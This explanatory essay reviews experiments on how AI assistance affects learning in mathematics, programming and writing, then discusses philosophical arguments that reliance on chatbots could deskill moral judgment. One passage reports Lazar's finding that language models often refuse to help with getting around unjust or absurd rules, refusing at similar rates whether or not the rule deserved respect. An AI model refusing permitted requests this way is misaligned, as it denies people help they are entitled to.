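Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults in the United States for three short online experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use a chatbot, GPT-5, on the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. The comparison group had no AI. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution when they got a problem wrong, and they could skip any problem.

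The second experiment added a short pretest before 11 problems with the chatbot and three without. The third used multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, five with the chatbot and three without. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
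| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the comparison group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the AI group kept weak participants like those removed from the comparison group.

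In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people before anyone had the chatbot, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The remaining difference in skipping could be due to chance. In the reading experiment, they also screened people beforehand, and both differences were statistically significant.

### Less able or less willing?

Adults who can do fractions at the start of a 15-minute session may have stopped trying by the end, or missed practice that the comparison group got. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in that time.

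Some people seem to have tried less. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so skipping accounts for part of the gap. Leaving out skipped problems narrows the gap from 6 points to 4 in the second fraction experiment, where the AI group solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted and the comparison group about 83 percent. For reading, the gap narrows from 13 points to 7, with the groups solving about 83 and 90 percent. This calculation is rough, because the people who skipped problems may have been the weaker ones, and people can also try less without skipping anything.

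Participants had little reason to persist, because Liu and colleagues had told them that their pay did not depend on correct answers. A bonus for each correct answer would have shown how much of the gap came from differences in effort.

Missed practice could explain much of the rest. The comparison group had just worked through a series of fractions and seen the solutions to any they got wrong. One of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. In the second experiment, the test was also harder than the pretest. The pretest problems each took one step, but one test problem took two and another took three. The comparison group still did about as well on the test as on the pretest, which suggests that practice had helped. Scores fell by 11 points among people who had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, as one would expect if they faced harder problems without having practiced.

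People missed a refresher on fractions, and some of them gave up sooner. This isn't good evidence of deskilling, because nothing indicates that they had lost their knowledge of fractions. It also isn't never-skilling, since they had learned fractions long before.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up. The first is that instant answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels like more effort. The second is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. The experiments also don't show how long the reluctance lasts, because the test came immediately after the chatbot was removed.

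At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst on both measures, but they had chosen to use the chatbot that way. The 37 people who ignored it solved far more problems than the comparison group, even though both groups worked unaided throughout. Ignoring the chatbot can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although all the groups scored similarly on the three easy pretest problems. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated from the start.

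### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow. They had 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

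Afterward, the participants took a quiz without AI on the Trio concepts they had just used. It asked them to find errors in code, explain what code did and answer questions about how the library works. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives the average scores as 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others. (The paper puts the difference at 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

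The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they explain it well. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Programmers without AI also ran into many more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it. They had to work out what was wrong, which gave them practice at what the quiz later tested.

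Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six styles of use.

| Style of AI use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
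| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Effort seems to have helped the programmers only when it went into understanding the code. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code were busy throughout, but they were the slowest and learned the least. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

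The groups are tiny, and the 86 percent comes from two people. Anthropic says this part of the study doesn't establish that the styles caused the scores. The difference between the 50 and 67 percent averages is better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose at random who could use the AI.

None of the programmers had any skill with Trio to lose, so "never-skilling", the term used in The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, describes the result more accurately than Shen and Tamkin's "erosion" of skills. Even that may be too strong for an hour's work, since anyone who scored badly could have learned Trio the following week. It would be more worrying if the same thing happened with every new tool throughout a programmer's training. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people can perform well by "basically borrowing skills from the AI" without developing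 them themselves.

Anthropic calls the programmers mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so long experience apparently did not make up for the missed practice.

The study may understate the effect of newer tools. Its assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas a coding agent can write and test a whole program with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with agents. Programmers may need to know less about a library when an agent writes the code, but someone still has to notice the agent's mistakes, and the AI group was weakest at finding errors.

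### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

The chatbot in the fractions experiments gave answers to anyone who asked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot of this kind with one that gave only hints. The study ran in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, and was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

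Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the semester. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot instructed to help with the problem at hand. The remaining classes had the same model, but the researchers also told it to ask what the student had tried, give hints and never reveal the full solution. They also gave it the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

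| Resources during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These scores are out of 100 and adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades. In relative terms, practice scores rose 48 percent with the plain chatbot and 127 percent with the hints. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used textbooks, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Students who had received hints lost their lead from practice and did about as well as the textbook group.

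In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and only 51 percent of its answers were right. If its bad reasoning had confused students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it tended to get wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They think students mostly copied answers, because the most common messages to the plain chatbot just asked for the answer. Students with the other chatbot more often asked for help or proposed their own solutions, and did so more as the semester went on.

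The exam counted toward the students' grades, so they had more reason to try than the people doing fractions online. That makes reduced effort a less likely explanation for the students' lower scores. But practice also counted toward their grades, which gave them a good reason to copy.

The students were still learning the material, although their teachers had already covered it once. The study shows that they got less out of practice, which is a step toward never-skilling. It can't show that anyone got worse, because the students had taken no unaided test on these topics before the sessions. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had received hints thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise.

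Hamsa Bastani has since worked on a tutor that also chooses which problem a student should try next. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a test of it in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Students who got problems matched to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on exams than students who got the same problems in a fixed order. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the experiment can't show whether either group learned more than it would have without AI. But it suggests that a tutor's benefit depends partly on which problems it gives students.

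### When practice with AI helped

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for writing. In their first experiment, 2,238 adults took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. One group then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to those principles, a second group rewrote it alone, and a third didn't practice. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

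People who had practiced with AI spent less time and effort than those who had practiced alone, but wrote better letters on their own, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large a day later. When the researchers asked 150 other people to predict the outcome, nearly two thirds expected practice without AI to work better.

A later experiment helps explain why. Participants who only looked at a letter that the AI had revised, without doing any practice, improved as much as those who had used the tool. They learned from the example, since a good cover letter shows the principles at work and a reader can imitate it. But reading that 3/4 ÷ 1/2 is 3/2 doesn't teach someone how to divide fractions. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where an answer often doesn't reveal how to reach it.

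The comparison groups also differed. A day after the first experiment, people who had practiced writing cover letters without AI wrote no better than people who hadn't practiced, so using AI replaced little useful practice. People who did fractions without AI saw the solution whenever they made a mistake, and programmers working without AI learned from their errors.

Lira and colleagues also compared the AI with help from 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years of experience. People who practiced with AI scored slightly higher, by 0.20 standard deviations. But those scores came from another AI model, which rated how well the letters followed the same five principles the AI tool taught. When human judges chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, the two groups did equally well. In the first experiment, judges slightly preferred the letters of people who had practiced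 with AI. These letters won 54 percent of their comparisons, compared with 50 percent for letters by people who had practiced alone.

The participants could all write letters already, and the AI helped them improve, so this is neither deskilling nor never-skilling. But each person used the tool only once. Someone who had it write every letter for a year might stop learning from the examples.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterward, the students allowed to use it earlier averaged 63.5 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for the rest. A week later they were still ahead, by 53.9 to 50.0 percent, and they wrote better essays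 without AI.

Both groups of students spent about the same total time learning, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching, which could teach them more about the topic. The students also knew that their payment depended on how well they did. The programmers received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so those who saved time finished early.

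The students' tests mainly measured knowledge of the topic, which isn't quite the same as skill. Still, the result is evidence against never-skilling, because students with AI learned more in the same time. Other essay experiments have been less encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2025 experiment by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but showed no detectable difference in how much they had learned.

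AI can also help people learn mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on problems from four areas of mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while those who got no help improved by less than 2 percent. As with the cover letters, the comparison group gained almost nothing from working alone. So the subject matters less than whether the AI shows people how to do the work and whether they have another way to learn it.

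### Answers and explanations

Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and found a pattern like the one among the programmers. A week later, students who mainly used it to explain concepts were still ahead of the group that had worked without AI. Students who had it write for them submitted better essays on the first day, but wrote no better than the others once they had to work alone. Only 9 percent of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them.

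In all three studies that compared them, people who asked for hints or explanations did better afterward than people who asked for finished work. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that the programmers and the Middlebury students chose how to use AI. A student who wants to understand gene editing will probably ask more questions about it, and would probably learn more even without AI.

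The Turkish experiment largely avoids this problem, because classes did not choose their chatbot. Students with the hint-giving version scored about 5 points higher on the exam than students with the plain one. However, the hint-giving version also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so withholding answers may not explain the whole difference. A test of withholding alone would give both chatbots the same information and let only one reveal the answer.

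In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people also asked for AI help more often when it was cheap. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests an interface that gives people feedback meant to help them regulate their own use of AI, and reports that this reduced offloading.

Asking AI for explanations may prevent harm to learning without helping people learn more than they would alone. In the second fraction experiment, people who used the chatbot for hints solved 76 percent of the test problems, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. The 12 programmers with the three better styles averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without AI. In Turkey, students with the hint-giving chatbot and students with the textbook got almost identical exam scores. Only the Middlebury students who asked for explanations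 did better than the group without AI, perhaps because they knew little about their topics and had only half an hour to learn about them.

How much people already know may also affect what they learn from finished work. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers later did better work unaided, but junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers may recognize what is good about a draft without an explanation. In the cover-letter experiments, though, weak and strong writers benefited about equally, possibly because they had all just had a lesson on what to look for.

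## The argument that moral judgment can be deskilled

Students and programmers who had AI do their work learned less than those who asked it for explanations. People can also ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague or lend money to a brother, and accept the answer without working out why it is right. Some philosophers argue that people who leave such decisions to machines could lose moral skill, or never acquire it.

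Nobody appears to have tested this argument by comparing people's unaided moral judgment before and after a long period of using AI. It therefore relies on research about other skills, and that research is easy to overstate. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, lists weakened moral judgment among the harms that researchers have found from dependence on AI in healthcare. One of the three sources for the list is the Polish colonoscopy study, which counted adenomas and did not measure moral judgment.

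### Vallor's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied it to soldiers, and in 2015 she extended it to new media and to robots that care for people. It has four steps:

1. People acquire moral skill by dealing with moral situations repeatedly and getting feedback on how they did.
2. Technology can take those situations away, or change them so that people get less practice or less feedback.
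3. Without practice, people may never acquire the skill, or may lose it if they had it.
4. Technology can therefore leave people with less moral skill, even when the machine decides well.

Vallor draws on Aristotle's idea that people become honest or brave through practice. A child copies an honest adult, and after years of telling the truth knows whom to tell, when, and how much to say. Vallor calls this know-how moral skill. Virtue also requires using the skill reliably and for good reasons, so a manager who treats staff fairly only to avoid lawsuits may have some of the skill without the virtue. But well-meaning people who lack the skill will keep making mistakes.

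The third step covers both failing to acquire a skill (never-skilling) and losing one (deskilling). It is plausible for technical skills, since some pilots could no longer navigate by radio beacon and some accountants had forgotten a tax calculation. Whether it is also plausible for moral skill depends largely on whether people acquire that skill through practice and feedback, as the first step assumes.

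Vallor concludes only that moral deskilling can happen. She says that whether a particular technology deskills its users is an empirical question. She also acknowledges that people associate such worries with moral panics, like the 1920s fear that the telephone would ruin people's ability to deal with one another.

### Soldiers, phone users and carers

Vallor's main example is a military whose robots choose targets and fire, while a human supervisor can veto each shot. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to decide, and dozens or hundreds of machines to watch. Vallor argues that anyone who overrules a decision should have made many similar ones, and learned from people who already made them well. If robots make all such decisions, future supervisors will have nowhere to get that experience. This would mostly be never-skilling, in which people never acquire a skill, though the first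 supervisors may have experience from fighting in person.

*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre that illustrates the skill involved. In 2004, Scharre's sniper team was hiding near the Afghan border when a girl of five or six, who was spotting for Taliban fighters, came toward them with some goats. The laws of war technically made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team even suggested shooting her. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) warns that a targeting system could correctly identify someone as a lawful target but miss the facts that make it wrong to attack them.

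Vallor doubts that soldiers could learn this in a classroom or a simulator, because a simulation lacks the moral weight of real killing. This argument is convincing for fear and remorse, but less so for noticing that a target is a child, which a soldier could practice on video.

In the new-media example, the threatened skill is attention. Someone who keeps glancing at a phone during a conversation may miss that a friend is upset. Žnidarič and colleagues report that people who often switch between media are more distractible and have slightly more everyday lapses of attention. They also report that cutting down on multitasking can improve attention in the short term, which suggests that at least some of the problem is temporary. These studies measured attention, so they support that part of the example, but they don't show that distracted people become worse at recognizing a friend's distress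 when they do look up.

*Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains that Vallor regards caring as a set of skills, such as talking with patients, touching them and sensing how they feel, which carers develop through experience. A care robot that took over all of this would deprive carers of practice. But one that only did the heavy physical lifting could leave them less exhausted and give them more time to talk with patients.

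Vallor thinks technology could also raise moral skill. An AI system might point out morally important facts on a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their decisions fit the military's own standards of restraint. Such feedback may have helped the newly trained Polish endoscopists, but it would be harder to give on moral decisions, because someone would first have to decide which ones were mistakes.

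### Verdicts without reasons

*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, Australian National University's plan for a research project led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, gives two arguments that moral judgment can be deskilled. The first, which is close to Vallor's, is that people develop moral judgment through experience, and automation takes that experience away. The second is that people tend to defer to automated systems, which often deliver verdicts without showing the reasons behind them. People who rely on these systems may therefore stop connecting moral decisions with the reasons for them.

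The plan gives the example of a high court that stops publishing its reasoning and has an AI simply rule for one side or the other. Lawyers would then study how to predict the AI's rulings instead of thinking about what the law requires, and they would gradually get worse at legal reasoning.

Lazar and his colleagues started this project in 2019, before chatbots could discuss a moral problem sensibly. Language models can now explain their verdicts at length and answer objections, so the argument in its original form no longer applies to chatbots, though it still applies to systems that give a judge or a welfare office only a score. The project plan itself recommended building AI that could present reasons, as a way to prevent deskilling.

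However, the reasons a chatbot gives may not be what produced its verdict. Wood and Rebera classify language models as opaque because even their developers can't fully trace how an input leads to an output. The possible mismatch matters a good deal for deciding whether to trust the verdict but less for learning, since law students can learn from a well-argued judgment even if the judge decided on a hunch.

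A more serious problem for learning is that chatbots can argue for almost anything. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar writes that current models easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. Someone who hopes to hear that a lie was harmless may get a good argument that it was, and then have little reason to look for a better one. The dermatology experiment gives reason to worry about this, because physicians usually gave up their correct answers when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one.

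Whether AI advice weakens moral judgment also depends largely on whether people think about the reasons given. A clear moral explanation might teach people, as the AI-revised cover letters did. But someone who reads only the conclusion, "you should tell her," gets no more practice than the lawyers with the silent court.

### How far the comparison with flying and endoscopy holds

*Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, by Green, compares morality to flying. Airlines leave the easy parts of a flight to the autopilot and the hard parts to the pilots, who need to stay good at them. Similarly, most people can avoid stealing and violence automatically, but they need skill when they face pressure to do wrong or have to judge a complex case.

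Autopilot handles routine flying and leaves the hard cases to pilots. With chatbots, people would probably do the reverse, settling easy moral questions themselves, such as whether to steal a coworker's lunch, and asking for advice on hard ones. They would then lose practice at the part of morality that takes the most skill, which makes the worry about deskilling stronger than it is for pilots.

Other differences weaken the argument. Long-haul pilots rarely land an aircraft, whereas people make small moral choices all day, such as whether to interrupt, admit a mistake or laugh at a cruel joke. Even someone who consults a chatbot every morning makes most of these choices alone. But practice at one skill may not preserve another. The pilots Casner studied flew regularly and still navigated badly without their computer. Everyday choices may keep people tactful and honest without giving them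 much practice at weighing a long, difficult dilemma.

A chatbot that gives advice also takes over less than many other machines do.

| Technology | Noticing what matters | Weighing it | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot and flight computer | Mostly the machine | Mostly the machine | Machine |
| AI that marks polyps | Doctor and machine | Doctor | Doctor |
| Armed robot with a supervisor | Machine | Machine, unless vetoed | Machine |
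| Chatbot asked for advice | Person | Chatbot, or both | Person |

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have already noticed that something is wrong and picked out the facts to mention. Lazar thinks that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. After getting the advice, the person still has to apologize or refuse a boss's request, which takes courage and tact. AI advice is therefore a milder threat than Vallor's armed robots, and it mainly threatens the ability to weigh moral considerations. Bainbridge had the same concern about computers that advise plant operators.

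Airlines can measure how far a pilot strays from the glide slope, and clinics can count the adenomas their doctors find, but people disagree about what a good moral decision is. This makes moral deskilling harder to detect but no less likely. It might also mean that moral judgment isn't a skill, if a skill needs some standard of success, as Schuster and Lazar hold in work that Ferdman cites. But moral judgment has some standards even where people don't agree on the answer. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that a doctor who never noticed the patient was frightened has missed something important.

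Feedback on moral judgments is often slow, and sometimes it never comes. Someone who urges a friend to leave a marriage may never find out whether it was good advice. This complicates Vallor's argument, because if people need feedback to build moral skill, they may have built little of it in such cases and so have little to lose. The lack of feedback also means that people whose judgment did get worse might not notice.

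Finally, unaided moral skill can still matter even though a chatbot is available almost everywhere, because some decisions can't wait. The aid's availability (q in the break-even formula) is now close to 1 for decisions that people can sleep on, but it is much lower when someone makes a racist remark at dinner or a soldier has to obey or refuse an order at once. If people lose skill by taking their slow decisions to a chatbot, they may make these fast ones worse.

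### Individuals or institutions

Sigurd Hovd of the Peace Research Institute Oslo thinks Vallor looks for the loss in the wrong place. Hovd argues that her military example works only if military virtue is a special kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If courage in war is a form of ordinary courage, a decent person already has most of the necessary skill from civilian life and mainly has to learn to apply it in war.

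Hovd gives two reasons to reject the idea of a special military virtue. If such a virtue existed, civilians would have no basis for judging what an army does, which would undermine democratic control. Most soldiers also see too little combat to build a new moral skill from nothing.

Hovd illustrates the point with Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. In 1968, Thompson came upon US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and landed his helicopter between the soldiers and the fleeing villagers. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a Georgia family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his time in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. But a single biography is weak evidence, and some of the soldiers who took part in the massacre had presumably been scouts and churchgoers too.

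Vallor could accept that much moral skill carries over from civilian life and still hold that some of it, such as judging how much force is justified, requires experience in war. Hovd's reply is also less reassuring about chatbots than about weapons. Armed robots don't make decisions in civilian life, so soldiers can still develop moral skill there. A chatbot can advise people about their children, friends and colleagues as well as their work, so it could reduce practice in the parts of life where Hovd expects people to get it.

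In Hovd's own account, the danger comes from technology that changes what an institution can do. Drones made air strikes cheaper and safer for the side using them, so the United States could carry out many more. Each strike might seem justified on its own, while the people below lived in constant fear of the next one. No single operator would see the whole effect, and military leaders might not have the knowledge or the incentives to respond to it. Hovd compares the operators to basketball players who are as able as before but whose abilities no longer fit the game because the rules have changed.

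This is a serious problem, but it isn't deskilling in the usual sense, because nobody has lost an ability. It would also need a different remedy, since more practice at moral judgment wouldn't help a drone operator who can see only one strike at a time.

Ferdman also emphasizes institutions and social conditions, but still thinks that individuals lose the skill. People learn a skill from mentors and by living among others who value it. Someone who learns it only superficially never comes to appreciate mastery and has little reason to seek it. If this happens to enough people, the next generation has fewer mentors. Ferdman concludes that we can't expect individuals to resist deskilling through willpower alone. *Rituals and Machines* similarly objects to blaming people for their choice of technology, as if they chose with perfect freedom, and suggests shared rituals as a way to maintain moral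 habits.

The Finnish accounting firm fits this account fairly well, because its managers had let the accountants skip training. But the firm could rebuild the skill from regulations, manuals and old reports. A community that had lost moral skill could also consult books, but it is less clear how much they would help.

### Can people learn moral judgment by studying?

If people can learn moral judgment from books and discussion, losing everyday practice need not do much harm, and a chatbot that explains its reasoning might even be a good teacher. The Australian National University plan considers this possibility but argues that people have to be sensitive to what matters in a situation before they can judge it, and that they are unlikely to develop this sensitivity without experience. Vallor says more bluntly that books on ethics and the laws of war don't make anyone act well.

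Language models are a test of this disagreement because they learned to discuss moral problems largely from text, without having to keep a promise or face someone they had hurt. Lazar thinks they acquired some deep moral understanding this way. If so, practice in living isn't necessary for everything that Vallor and the university's plan count as moral judgment. But these models trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a person might still need experience to reach the same level.

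Evidence that people who study ethics for a living judge moral problems better than others is mixed at best. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to compare written analyses of everyday moral problems without telling them who had produced each one. The public rated professional philosophers' analyses no higher than those of people without philosophical training. The comparison slightly favored the untrained group, because it used the best of about five of their answers to each problem but the best of only three from philosophers. The judges may also have missed qualities that another philosopher would have noticed.

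Even if study improves moral reasoning, it may not improve conduct. Lazar separates the ability to recognize and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually think of a doctorate in moral philosophy as the most direct route. Study could plausibly replace some lost practice at weighing a problem, but it is a poor substitute for practice at telling a friend an unwelcome truth.

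### Deferring to a better advisor

Even if people lose some moral skill, they might be right to rely on an advisor who judges better than they do. Before chatbots existed, philosophers had already debated moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an advisor holds it, without understanding why it is right.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes a woman named Eleanor who has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what to think about similar cases. Eleanor might have no idea whether the same reasons apply to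 wearing leather. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that correctly answers moral questions. He argues that people who rely on it may do the right thing and still fall short of virtue, because their feelings and habits don't match their new beliefs. Someone who learns from the app that a joke was cruel may not feel sorry, and may not notice the next cruel joke. Howell also suggests that deferring to the app can get in the way of becoming virtuous, which is close to the worry about moral deskilling.

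Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). People often ask friends what they ought to do, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. A manager choosing between a friend and a stranger for a job may ask an outsider in order to be fair. On Sliwa's view, when deference does seem wrong, the deference itself is often not the problem. If someone has to ask whether it is acceptable to torture a cat for fun, it is disturbing that they didn't already know.

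Sliwa is persuasive about occasional advice, but a person could be right to ask each time and still be less able to judge alone after years of asking. A pharmacist who has good reason to skip each check faces the same problem. Hills and Howell could be right that deference is a poor basis for a moral belief even if it never weakens anyone's skill. Their arguments give reasons to value moral understanding, but they aren't evidence that people are losing it.

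The case for deferring also depends on how good the advisor is. In 2026, Lazar wrote that current models are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human." One reason is a project in which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for judging analyses of moral cases. The best models' analyses met only about 60 to 70 percent of these criteria. But when Lazar's group had models write criteria from the same instructions the philosophers had used, the models' criteria matched the philosophers' by up to 89 percent and were less ambiguous.

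Wood and Rebera are more skeptical. They argue that people can respond to moral situations in ways that no set of rules captures, and that if rules could capture these abilities, developers would probably have programmed them into machines already. This argument is weak against language models, which learn from examples rather than programmed rules. It is stronger for situations that text describes badly, such as a tense standoff at a checkpoint.

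Lazar's own results show some clear weaknesses in the models. Models often refuse to help people get around rules that are unjust or absurd, and OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. A person who always deferred to such an advisor might learn to obey rules too readily. Models' preferences also become less consistent on topics far from their training.

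The university's plan gives two practical reasons to preserve moral skill even if the advisor is better on average. People can often handle a strange new case because they have dealt with many simple ones, so if the advisor handles the simple ones, they may be unprepared when it fails. Moral norms also change, but AI trained on past data tends to reproduce past values, so someone has to be able to tell when it needs correcting. Vallor adds that moral skill is valuable in itself. People regret the loss of handicrafts even when factories make good products, and she thinks they have far more reason to regret the loss of moral skill.

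Someone who cares only about getting decisions right should accept some loss of skill if the advisor is good enough and available often enough. People who agree with Vallor or Hills will want a larger benefit before accepting the same loss, because they also value people understanding what they are doing. How people respond to a chatbot's moral advice is a separate, experimental question.

### How to measure moral skill

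The Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, is one of the best-known tests of moral reasoning. In the original version, people read six short dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. For each dilemma, they rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. The first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, for a total of 60 points across the six dilemmas.

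Some considerations appeal to self-interest or to obeying the law. Others appeal to principles, such as basic rights, that people could use to judge the law itself. The main score, P, is the share of points that go to principles:

P = 100 × (points for principled considerations) / 60

Someone who gives 24 points to principled considerations scores 40. The verdict doesn't count, so a person can score well whether or not they would steal the drug. This partly avoids disagreement about the right answer, but the scoring still rests on the assumption that principled reasons are better. In a 1983 study by Emler and colleagues, conservative students raised their scores when asked to answer as a left-wing radical would, so the score may partly reflect politics.

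The test could also miss the kind of loss that AI advice might cause. People taking it have to recognize good considerations in a list, and someone who has read a chatbot's moral advice for years might remain good at that while becoming worse at thinking of considerations without help.

Kilov and colleagues designed a task closer to what people do in life. They object that the writers of most moral test cases have already done the hard part by leaving out everything irrelevant. They had people and language models read a case, identify the morally relevant facts, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgment, and say what else they would need to know.

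The study's first experiment used 12 published cases. None of the six language models did worse than the untrained people on any part of the task, and several did better. The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41 percent of comparisons with the human answers on this part, according to the study's statistical model. But the models were compared with the best of several human answers, so even a model that lost narrowly may have done better than a typical person.

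These models are now old. Lazar reports a newer test with 1,000 cases, in which his group added irrelevant details and other distractions. Current models picked out largely the same facts with and without the distractions. This shows the models are hard to distract, though a model could overlook the same important fact both times. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

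Researchers could adapt this method to people. For example, they could give someone a case about a family dinner that mentions, in a single line among details about the food, that the grandmother has stopped opening her mail, and see whether the person notices. They could then change one important fact and see whether the person's judgment changes sensibly, which would test something like what Hills calls moral understanding. Neither step requires agreement about the final verdict, and both would work in a withdrawal test.

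Written cases can't show whether people act on their judgment. The university's plan proposed an experiment on conduct. People would make moral decisions by themselves, with partial automation or with full automation, and then have a chance to cheat on another task. More cheating after full automation would be worrying, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost moral skill during the experiment. They might still know that cheating was wrong but temporarily care less.

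## How people respond to moral advice from chatbots

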